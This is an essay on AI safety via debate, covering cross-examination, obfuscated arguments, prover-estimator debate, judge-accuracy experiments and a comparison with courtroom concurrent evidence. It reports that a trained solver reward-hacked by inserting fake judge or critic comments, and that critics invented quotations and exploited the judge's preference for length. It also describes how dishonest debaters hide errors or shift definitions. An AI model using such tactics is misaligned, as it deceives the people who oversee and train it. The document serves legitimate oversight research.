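Suppose the question is whether a delivery can cross a bridge with a 40-tonne limit. The lorry weighs 15 tonnes empty and 45 tonnes with its cargo, so the right answer is no. Debater A argues for yes in two steps: (1) the lorry weighs less than 40 tonnes, and (2) if the lorry weighs less than 40 tonnes, the delivery can cross. If debater B attacks the first step by mentioning the cargo, A replies that "the lorry" meant the vehicle alone. If B attacks the second step by saying that the bridge must carry the cargo too, A replies that "the lorry" included the cargo. Each step is true under one meaning of "the lorry", and the judge examines only the step that B attacks.

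Barnes and Christiano's remedy was to let B cross-examine an earlier copy of A, saved when A made its argument. Before choosing a step to attack, B asks the copy whether "the lorry" includes the cargo. The copy hasn't seen any later argument, so it can't tailor its answer to B's attack. B attacks the first step if the copy says the cargo is included, and the second if it says the cargo is excluded. If A then changes the meaning, B can show the judge the copy's answer.

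A judge could resolve one vague term without help, but letting debaters question each other matters more when an argument contains many such terms and the debaters have too little space to define them all. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers that a debater chooses to quote. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent from two moves earlier. It also proposes tools for inspecting the opponent's internal workings, so that a debater could show the judge evidence of deceptive reasoning.

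Researchers can't copy a person, so in debates between people, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement could answer instead. Barnes and Christiano thought cross-examination helped in several practical examples, but their impression is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. They also worried that training would reward a debater for answers that its own copies could predict but its opponent could not, and that this might make training unstable.

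### What questioning adds in theory

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to estimate how far debate could expand the range of questions a judge can decide. In their analogy, a program that can perform only a modest number of steps represents the human judge. Alone, it can answer only easy questions. If one AI system presents an answer with evidence, the program can also judge answers that are hard to find but easy to check, such as a factor of a large number.

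Debate between perfect players can solve a much larger class of problems, called PSPACE. This contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting the prime numbers up to about a billion shows how a debate can shorten the judge's work. Debater A states the total for the whole range and for each half. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong too, and debater B says which. A then divides that half in the same way. After about 30 rounds only one number is left, and the judge just has to check whether it is prime.

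This method works only if the judge can read each claim. In harder problems, a single stage of the computation can be too large to write down, so A has to describe it vaguely and can change the details later, as with the lorry. With cross-examination, B can ask separate copies of A about different details. The copies can't communicate, so they are likely to contradict each other unless A settled the details in advance.

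According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), letting debaters question each other extends the problems debate can settle from a class called PSPACE to a more complex class called NEXP. A "yes" answer to a NEXP problem has a proof that a computer can check, but the proof's length may double each time the question grows by one symbol. The judge needs to see only the few details in dispute. Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and can therefore find any error. Irving and colleagues stressed that their comparison with PSPACE was only an analogy, and they did not expect real AI systems to solve every problem in that class.

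### Errors that neither debater can find

In December 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported a problem that cross-examination did not solve. A dishonest debater could often make an argument with so many plausible steps that the honest debater couldn't find the error, despite knowing the conclusion was false. They called this an obfuscated argument and believed they could construct one for every physics question they were studying.

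*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. Debater A claims that the number is prime. A divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Debater B knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to find a factor to say which.

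If A divides the range in half each time, B can only guess which half to challenge. After 20 rounds there are about a million possible final claims. If only one is false, B has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching it, so the judge will almost certainly examine a true claim.

Questioning an earlier copy of A doesn't help, because the copy doesn't know where the factor is either. A can define every term clearly and answer every question consistently, so B has no contradiction to show the judge. B can say there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a long, correct argument.

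Barnes and Christiano also gave a general method for hiding an error. To defend a false conclusion, A picks a statement that is about 50% likely to be true, then claims both that the statement is true and that, if it is true, the conclusion follows. In formal logic exactly one of these claims is false, the first if the statement is false and the second if it is true. A can then defend each claim with a similar pair, hiding the error among four claims, then eight.

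The judge can still trust an argument that is short enough to check in full, or one whose conclusion would be wrong only if many of its steps were wrong. Barnes and Christiano thought many important decisions couldn't be justified by either kind.

### Prover-estimator debate

In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided obfuscated arguments by requiring a debater to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies one version, in which a debater works through a computation and states how likely each possible next digit is. Its opponent, called the cross-examiner, either accepts the stated probability or stops the debate, rather than asking questions. The judge then has to check only the disputed probability, but writing out a whole argument gives up much of the efficiency of a short debate.

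Prover-estimator debate, which the same three researchers proposed in 2025, lets debaters break an argument down without requiring the critic to locate the error. One debater, the prover, answers the question and divides its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true. The debate proceeds as follows:

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives the probability that the right answer is yes.
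2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It also breaks the claim into a few smaller claims that would decide it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely each combination of true and false claims is.
4. The prover gains points if these new probabilities imply that the earlier one was wrong in the direction it predicted. It loses points if they imply an error in the other direction.
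5. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 on it.
6. When the claim is simple enough, a person judges it. The prover gains or loses points according to whether the estimator's last probability was wrong in the predicted direction.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and the number of points at stake increases from round to round.

Suppose the estimator gives the final claim an 80% chance of being true and the prover argues that this is too high. If the judge finds the claim false, the prover gains 0.8 points (before any scaling). If the judge finds it true, the prover loses 0.2. If such claims are true four times out of five, the gains and losses cancel out. The prover can gain points on average only if it has information that the estimator's probabilities leave out.

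Suppose the prover makes five claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator can say that each claim has an 80% chance of being true but exactly one is false, so the argument as a whole fails. The prover can't show that any of these probabilities is unreasonable. In the older form of debate, B would have had to guess which claim to attack and would usually have lost.

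### The guarantee and the assumption it needs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results that together make telling the truth the prover's best strategy. First, an honest prover can earn a positive average score against any estimator if it can answer all the smaller claims and its argument is stable, in a sense explained below. Second, for any dishonest prover, some estimator with comparable computing power keeps the prover's average score low.

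If the prover divides the argument into d levels and ρ (rho) measures how unstable the argument is, an honest prover's expected score is at least 1/ρ^(d+1). A prover that answers a fraction c of the questions correctly has an expected score of at most c/ρ^(d+1), plus a small margin of error. With ρ = 2 and d = 3, the honest prover's expected score is at least 1/16, while a prover that is right half the time has an expected score of at most about 1/32.

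An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts create only a small doubt about the conclusion. More precisely, if each of its claims has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is no more than ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of the published studies find effective. Even if one study in six had critical flaws, most studies would still support the drug, and they calculate that ρ is 4 however many studies there are. An argument that needs all of its steps is much less stable. Suppose exactly one of five steps is false, and it is equally likely to be any of them. Each step then has a 20% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 5, the worst possible value for five claims.

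Without stability, the protocol can't distinguish a true but delicate argument from an obfuscated one, so it rejects both. That means rejecting some right answers, but a dishonest prover still can't benefit. Mathematical proofs often depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check mathematical claims and using prover-estimator debate for less certain evidence.

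The original proof contained an error caused by the definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and became co-authors of the version dated July 2026. The corrected theorem also limits how many claims the prover can make at each step. The bound on the estimator's computing power includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims. The factor is 64 for two claims, about 33,000 for five and about a billion for ten.

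The theorem shows that a good enough estimator exists, but not that training will produce one. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train a prover and an estimator that both started as copies of a very small language model, with about one billion parameters. The two debated reading comprehension questions for up to 100 rounds of training, and larger models stood in for the human judge. The trained models did not learn to argue truthfully. Some runs exploited the estimator's weaknesses, and others settled into strategies that revealed nothing useful.

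Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can teach, and they argue that the models' size does not fully explain the result. But before training, the estimator sometimes failed even to state a valid probability. They also trained it directly on the larger models' verdicts, whereas in the theory it learns by competing with the prover. The experiment shows that the protocol is hard to put into practice, but it gives little evidence of how more capable models would behave.

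### Whether debate helps the judge

Most experiments use a simpler debate, in which the debaters argue over an answer without dividing it into formal claims. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared judges' beliefs before and after they heard the arguments. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, did not improve it. When groups of people combined their judgments by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Groups of AI judges did not improve significantly, even with more judges.

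The individual human judges were still wrong about 42% of the time after a debate. A debater can point out a real flaw without convincing the judge that it matters. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) uses questions with known answers to test whether deliberate rhetorical tactics give one side an advantage with human judges. It concludes that cognitive biases do undermine debate.

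The first experiments with language were less encouraging. In 2022, one- and two-turn debates between people did not significantly help judges answer questions about a text. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues tested longer debates about short stories. The judge could read only the passages the debaters quoted, but could respond to the debaters between turns. Debate worked well when skilled people argued, but not when the language model GPT-4 did. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues got good results with AI debaters, also using texts hidden from the judge, and found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Letting the judge ask questions had no significant effect on accuracy.

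Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind then tested tasks in which the judge had the same information as the debaters, and debate helped much less. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that debate on such tasks does not significantly outperform asking a weak AI judge directly. Part of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence that the judge could not otherwise see.

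The comparison with consultancy was also too favourable to debate. In many early experiments, researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that when the consultant was a person, many of the judges' errors happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An AI system that chose its own answer would probably argue for a wrong one less often.

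Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) addressed both problems in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. The judge, a weaker model, saw the whole task, and the proposer model argued for the answer it had produced itself. In debate, a critic could agree or disagree with that answer, while consultancy had no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. They scored how well the judge distinguished right answers from wrong ones, giving equal weight to each kind. They also examined samples of the judge's correct verdicts to see how often it had worked through the problem itself.

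| Debater and judge | Task | Change in the judge's score with debate | Verdicts the judge had checked itself (consultancy, then debate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
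| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge also checked the critic's argument. In the two pairs that did not improve, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's view instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. The experiment still helps explain why earlier results varied so much.

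Exchanges after the opening statements added almost nothing. Where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether it read the whole debate or only the opening statements. Letting the judge ask questions also made no significant difference in preliminary tests, which matches Khan's earlier finding. These results apply to judging finished answers, and Elasky and colleagues caution that longer debates might still help in training.

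### What debaters learn when they train to win

Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train AI systems, but most of these experiments did not use it for training. An early exception was *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), in which Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained models to debate stories hidden from the judge. They assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the training could not show whether debate leads a model to choose better answers.

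Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this with competition mathematics problems. A model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family wrote solutions, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answers were correct. The same unchanged judge was used in every run. In some runs the solver worked alone, while in others the same model also learned to act as a critic and earned more reward in that role when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

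The solver that worked alone soon learned to deceive the judge. It used authoritative language and inserted fake comments from the judge or the critic. About 30% of the way through training, this impersonation appeared in roughly 90% of its solutions. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, a problem known as reward hacking.

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver kept its accuracy. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it directly for correct answers. Keeping that accuracy matters more than the small difference in best scores, because without an answer key developers wouldn't know when to stop training. The main comparison used only three runs without a critic and four with one, but the solvers behaved very differently in the two conditions.

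The critic exploited the judge too. In early tests, its critiques grew so long that it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which left less room to explain a subtle error. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate even though the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

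Instructions to be honest had little effect on the critic. Kenton and colleagues told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely did. It learned the same habits when they told it only to give the strongest evidence against the solution. Some of its objections identified steps the solver had skipped, while others were quibbles about the problem's wording. When the researchers trained a critic to convince the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured, it improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to change.

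Letting the solver reply made no difference with the standard judge, but it helped when the researchers prevented the judge from reasoning at length. With this weaker judge, critics often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed them. When the solver could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, and the solver's accuracy almost matched its accuracy with the standard judge. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added nothing, but they were not training the debaters, and their judges could reason normally.

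The solver's reply was the only way to challenge the critic in these debates. Neither side could question an earlier copy of the other, so the experiment doesn't show whether Barnes and Christiano's form of cross-examination would have exposed the critic's false claims more effectively.

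## How closely concurrent evidence resembles AI debate

When OpenAI announced AI debate, it likened the two systems to "expert witnesses arguing to convince a jury". In the original proposal, Irving and colleagues pointed out that courts have specialists explain technical matters to judges and juries who lack their training. They thought that knowing when legal arguments reach the truth, and when they fail, would help people design AI debates.

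### Earlier comparisons with courts

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* discusses common criticisms of adversarial trials. The more skilful advocate may win, American prosecutors often have more money and better access to evidence than the defence, and lawyers can gain an advantage by keeping evidence secret until the trial. The paper also considers the inquisitorial alternative, in which a neutral official gathers and presents the evidence. An AI system could do that job only if developers already knew how to reward it for seeking the truth, which is the problem they hope debate will solve.

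*Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* covers the rules that limit what people can argue in court. Under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, for example, an American judge may exclude relevant evidence if it is much more likely to confuse or prejudice a jury than to inform it. Developers could train debaters to avoid similar arguments, or have a mediator remove them before the judge reads the debate. A mediator can remove arguments from written statements before the judge reads them, but not from experts talking freely in a courtroom.

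One reader of *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* warned that rules designed for deciding innocence or guilt might not suit other questions. Another asked why anyone should assume that evidence law has evolved towards finding the truth, when it also serves the legal system's other purposes. The same doubt applies to concurrent evidence, which courts adopted partly to save time.

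These authors compare AI debate only with trials in general, so the closer comparison with concurrent evidence is an inference from how the two procedures work.

| Feature | Concurrent evidence | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Usually has less expertise than the witnesses | Knows less than the debaters, or cannot see all their evidence |
| Rivals | Experts chosen by the parties | Two AI systems, often copies of one model |
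| Replies | In the same session | In the next turn |
| Focus | Disputed points in the joint report | Disputed claims chosen during the debate |
| Goal | To help the court | To win |
| Earlier answers | Reports, which an expert can later correct or reinterpret | In some versions, answers from an earlier copy |
| Coverage | Every disputed issue | In many versions, one line of argument |
| Other questioners | Lawyers and the judge | In some versions, the judge |
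| After the decision | Written reasons and a possible appeal | Often just a score, which can be used in training |

### What the two procedures share

Concurrent evidence and AI debate both give a less expert judge a critic who understands the subject. The critic can reply while the judge still remembers the point, and can point the judge to the part of an argument that is in doubt. This is less work for the judge than working through the whole subject alone.

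*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes a version of AI debate that looks much like a joint session. Two copies of the language model GPT-4o argue over whether a claim is true, citing reference sources. In each of three rounds, after both have spoken, the judge can question either of them, highlight an issue or ask for clarification.

Some AI debates also start from common facts, as courts ask experts to do. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, both debaters work from the same story. Each first presents the facts that favour its side without interpreting them. They then argue about what the facts mean, and cannot introduce new evidence in their rebuttals. This restriction prevents the surprises that caused trouble in the Monto coal litigation, but it would also prevent an expert from correcting a mistake with a document nobody had noticed.

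The judges in the two settings may be less alike than the table suggests. Edmond, Ferguson and Ward (2018) note in *Assessing concurrent expert evidence* that much of the evidence for the procedure comes from specialist courts and tribunals, where the person deciding often knows something about the field. A planning commissioner who hears two planners is better able to judge what they say than someone judging AI systems that know far more than any person.

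### A duty to the court and a reward for winning

An expert witness must put the court's interests ahead of the client's. The Federal Court of Australia tells experts to be willing to concede points and change their opinions, and its code requires them to try to reach agreement. The STEPS Centre describes concurrent evidence as replacing an adversarial process with one designed to be cooperative.

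The debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* received almost the opposite instructions. Each had to defend an assigned statement without conceding and was told to treat winning as the main objective. Researchers assign sides so that one debater always defends a wrong answer, which lets them measure how often the judge notices.

The original proposal is less rigid. Irving and colleagues let both debaters choose their own answers, even the same one, so neither has to lie. A debater can also admit that a question is too hard if it can convince the judge of this. But it cannot change its answer halfway through. In the holiday example, the debater who proposed Alaska would lose if it switched to Hawaii. By contrast, an expert who abandons a mistaken opinion during a joint session is doing what the court asked.

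When an expert witness concedes a point that damages the client's case, the judge has some reason to think the expert is honest. An AI debater, however, may concede a point it would probably lose merely as a tactic for winning on another.

Rewarding AI debaters for winning does have an advantage over relying on experts' duty to the court. An expert may overlook a colleague's mistake out of politeness, or keep quiet about one that helps the client. A debater gains from any flaw it can prove in its opponent's argument, so it has a reason to keep looking. If the judge cannot tell real flaws from invented ones, the debater also has a reason to invent them, as the critics in Kenton's training experiment did.

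### Holding a speaker to an earlier answer

An expert who departs from the joint report has already heard the rival's criticism, and can claim that the report's words meant something different. Under the Federal Court's code, an expert who gives a party a report and later changes a material opinion must give that party a supplementary report with the reasons. This makes the change visible, but the judge must still decide whether the expert learned something or was avoiding defeat.

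An earlier copy of a debater cannot adapt its answer in this way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes this idea as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking it whether a statement is true or false.

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, let a debater put the same question to fresh copies of the opponent about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. A court can't copy a witness, but it could ask each expert to write down key definitions before reading the other's report, which would make a later change easier to spot. Even then, the expert would remember everything that had happened since.

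Because the questioning happens away from the judge, cross-examination in AI debate is more like an American deposition than a joint session.

### Unequal experts and identical models

Money and experience can distort a joint session even when both experts are honest. In his paper for the Federal Court of Australia, Rares describes the economist Henry Ergas's objections that confident participants would dominate and that a lack of time would keep the discussion superficial. Rares replies that these fears had not come true in practice, though he accepts that people rarely explain in public why they performed badly.

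In AI debate, one model can argue both sides, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* suggests as a remedy for differences in skill and access to information. Long debates are also more practical for AI systems than for people in a courtroom. A model debating a copy of itself knows everything its opponent knows, while an expert witness may not know which studies the opposing expert read and left out.

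Identical debaters can still have unequal positions. Barnes and colleagues found that the dishonest side often divided a problem in a misleading way and then made claims that were individually true. If the honest debater could only respond, it had to argue within that framework. The researchers therefore had both sides present their own arguments at the same time. An expert who offers to write the joint report gains a similar advantage in framing the issues.

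Two debaters running on the same model are also more likely to have the same gaps in their knowledge. Two experts from different firms or schools of thought may at least have learned from different sources. Developers could use different models, but then one might be the better debater.

### One disputed step or the whole dispute

A joint session covers every issue on the agenda, and the judge then weighs the results together. Many debate protocols instead follow one disagreement until the judge can decide it. In Barnes and colleagues' rules, the winner of the last narrow round wins the whole debate. Irving and colleagues explain that a debater needs to find a flaw in only one of its opponent's arguments.

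This would be a poor way to choose between two valuations. A valuer who loses the argument over the warehouse sale may still have the better estimate of future growth, and the judge can use it. Irving and colleagues recognised a similar problem with arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence. They suggested that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack it only if the stated confidence is too high. They also suggested letting one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary, but they were not sure this would work in general.

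Narrowing a disagreement to a single point does not always produce something the judge can check. The cardiologists in *Halverson v Dobler* reduced their dispute to one question and still disagreed about it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes the same point about AI supervision. Most protocols rely on one person being able to judge each small part of a problem correctly, but human experts will still disagree about some parts, such as how much a particular experiment reveals about whether an AI system is scheming. Dividing the problem still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

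### Lawyers, reasons and appeals

Concurrent evidence is only one part of a trial. Lawyers can question the experts afterwards, call other witnesses to prove the facts, and challenge a figure that both experts accepted. A typical AI debate has nobody in the lawyers' role. A judge who can ask questions may do some of this work, but has to think of the questions without knowing the subject well.

Courts also allow a judge's reasoning to be checked. Rares cites *Fox v Percy*, in which members of Australia's High Court warned against relying too much on how witnesses appear. They preferred to rely on documents from the time, established facts and the logic of events. When a judge publishes reasons, the losing party can check whether the decision rests on that kind of evidence and appeal if it does not. A judge in a debate experiment may give only a choice or a probability.

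*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that legal systems change slowly and make judges deliberate, while choices made in training AI systems have immediate effects that multiply and lack built-in review. This matters for debate because the verdict can become a training signal. Human judges have limited time, so Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict their verdicts and using it for most debates. If the judges favour long answers, the model may learn that preference and reward long answers in every later debate it judges. Expert witnesses can also learn what judges like, but they have far fewer chances to practise.

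### Which flaws each procedure can reveal

The differences matter more for some flaws than for others.

| Flaw | Joint session | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| An error the rival can see | Yes, if the rival raises it and the judge understands | Yes, if the judge understands |
| A shifting definition | Often, if someone asks each expert what the term means | Often, with questions to an earlier copy |
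| An error both sides share | Rarely, unless a lawyer, judge or other witness finds it | Rarely |
| An error neither side can locate | No, but the judge can find the opinion unproven | Not reliably in ordinary debate, though some newer protocols can resist it |

Both procedures work best when one expert makes an error that the other can see, but even with a good critic the judge can still decide wrongly. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates between people, compared with 74% of consultancies, where the judge hears from only one expert. In 46% of the judges' mistakes after a debate, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching answers, so neither debater could respond to the judge's final reasoning. In a joint session,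 experts can respond to the judge's reasoning when an English judge summarises their positions.

A joint session cleared up the two senses of "risk" in the financial adviser's case, but neither expert was trying to hide the difference. A partisan who wants to keep a term vague can evade questions about it in an open discussion, as the dishonest side did in the early physics debates. A judge or lawyer can insist on an answer, but only after noticing the evasion. Questioning an earlier copy of an AI debater is better suited to exposing a shifting definition, because the copy cannot know which answer will be convenient.

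Courts and debates can both miss an error that the two sides share, because agreement can become a reason to stop looking. An agreed figure in a joint report usually goes unchallenged, and Barnes and colleagues told judges that they could accept any claim both debaters agreed on. Their rule assumes that at least one debater is honest, but an honest debater can be mistaken. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* similarly warns that people will become overconfident if they treat connected pieces of research as independent. Two copies of one model that accept the same claim provide much less than twice the evidence of one. A court has a better chance of finding a shared error, because lawyers can call the bookkeeper as a witness or ask for the original records.

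Agreement can also cause the opposite problem. Irving and colleagues worried that if both debaters accepted a true premise that the judge refused to believe, neither would have a reason to argue for it. In court, experts can explain the basis of their agreement in the joint report, and a debate protocol could require debaters to explain theirs.

An expert may be sure that a complicated financial model gives the wrong answer without being able to find the fault in its thousands of formulas. A joint session gives that expert no special way to prove it, but the judge can still reject the model if the party relying on it has not shown that it works. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* suggests a similar last resort for debate, in which a side wins only by positively proving its argument. This protects the judge from obfuscated arguments, but the judge can no longer learn from an opponent's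 failure to find a flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate deals with some of these arguments, but it also rejects sound ones that depend on every step. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes a newer protocol with worst-case guarantees, under a stronger standard for what counts as a winning strategy. Court rules require experts to state their reasoning, but courts have no comparable procedure for a judge to follow when that reasoning is too long for anyone in the room to check.

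### Whether ordinary cross-examination is a closer match

In traditional cross-examination, the expert answers a lawyer who usually knows less about the subject. The nearest equivalent in the AI experiments is consultancy, in which a judge questions a single expert. A joint session adds a qualified rival who can reply directly, which is also the main difference between debate and consultancy. The parallel is inexact because a judge at a traditional trial eventually hears both experts, so the ten-point difference between debate and consultancy does not estimate how much a joint session improves accuracy.

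AI debaters have motives more like those of lawyers than of expert witnesses. A lawyer tries to win within the rules and cannot switch sides even if the other party's expert sounds more convincing. An AI debater with an assigned answer combines a lawyer's goal with an expert's knowledge. Some partisan experts do the same, but courts treat that as a failure of the procedure.

Concurrent evidence is the closer match to AI debate for studying how one expert's criticism can help a less expert judge. Cross-examination by lawyers is a better guide to what people do when they must win, including how they exploit vague questions and witnesses' mistakes. Someone designing a debate protocol could learn from both.

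### How far lessons from courts apply to AI

Courts have decades of experience with agendas, joint statements and questions from a judge. A debate designer can try any of these practices without assuming that AI systems behave like expert witnesses.

Courts have not measured how often concurrent evidence leads to the right answer. Edmond and colleagues call the evidence for its effectiveness "largely anecdotal and impressionistic", and doubt that this evidence justifies extending judge-led sessions widely in general civil courts. A judge's favourable experience with the procedure cannot show that people would judge AI debates accurately.

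Courts have also never dealt with debaters like those that AI debate training could produce. Expert witnesses have careers outside court, a duty to be impartial and limited time to prepare. Nobody has trained them through thousands of contests to find whatever persuades a particular judge, and they can't produce arguments of any length on demand. If joint sessions rarely contain obfuscated arguments, that may be because witnesses have neither the incentive nor the ability to build them. Failures in court are hard to apply to AI debate too. When an expert dominates a quieter colleague, for example, we learn little about how a written debate between two copies of one model would go.

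The AI experiments have not settled the matter either. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* found that obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in debates about short stories, but its debaters could quote the text, and the questions did not require specialist knowledge. Irving has since said that experiments on supervising AI have been too underpowered to detect the problem. He hopes for more studies with human participants and for questions designed to provoke it. Experienced expert witnesses could take part in such studies, arguing over technical problems whose answers the researchers already know. The researchers could also ask some witnesses to help the judge and others to win, which would show how much the duty to the court matters.
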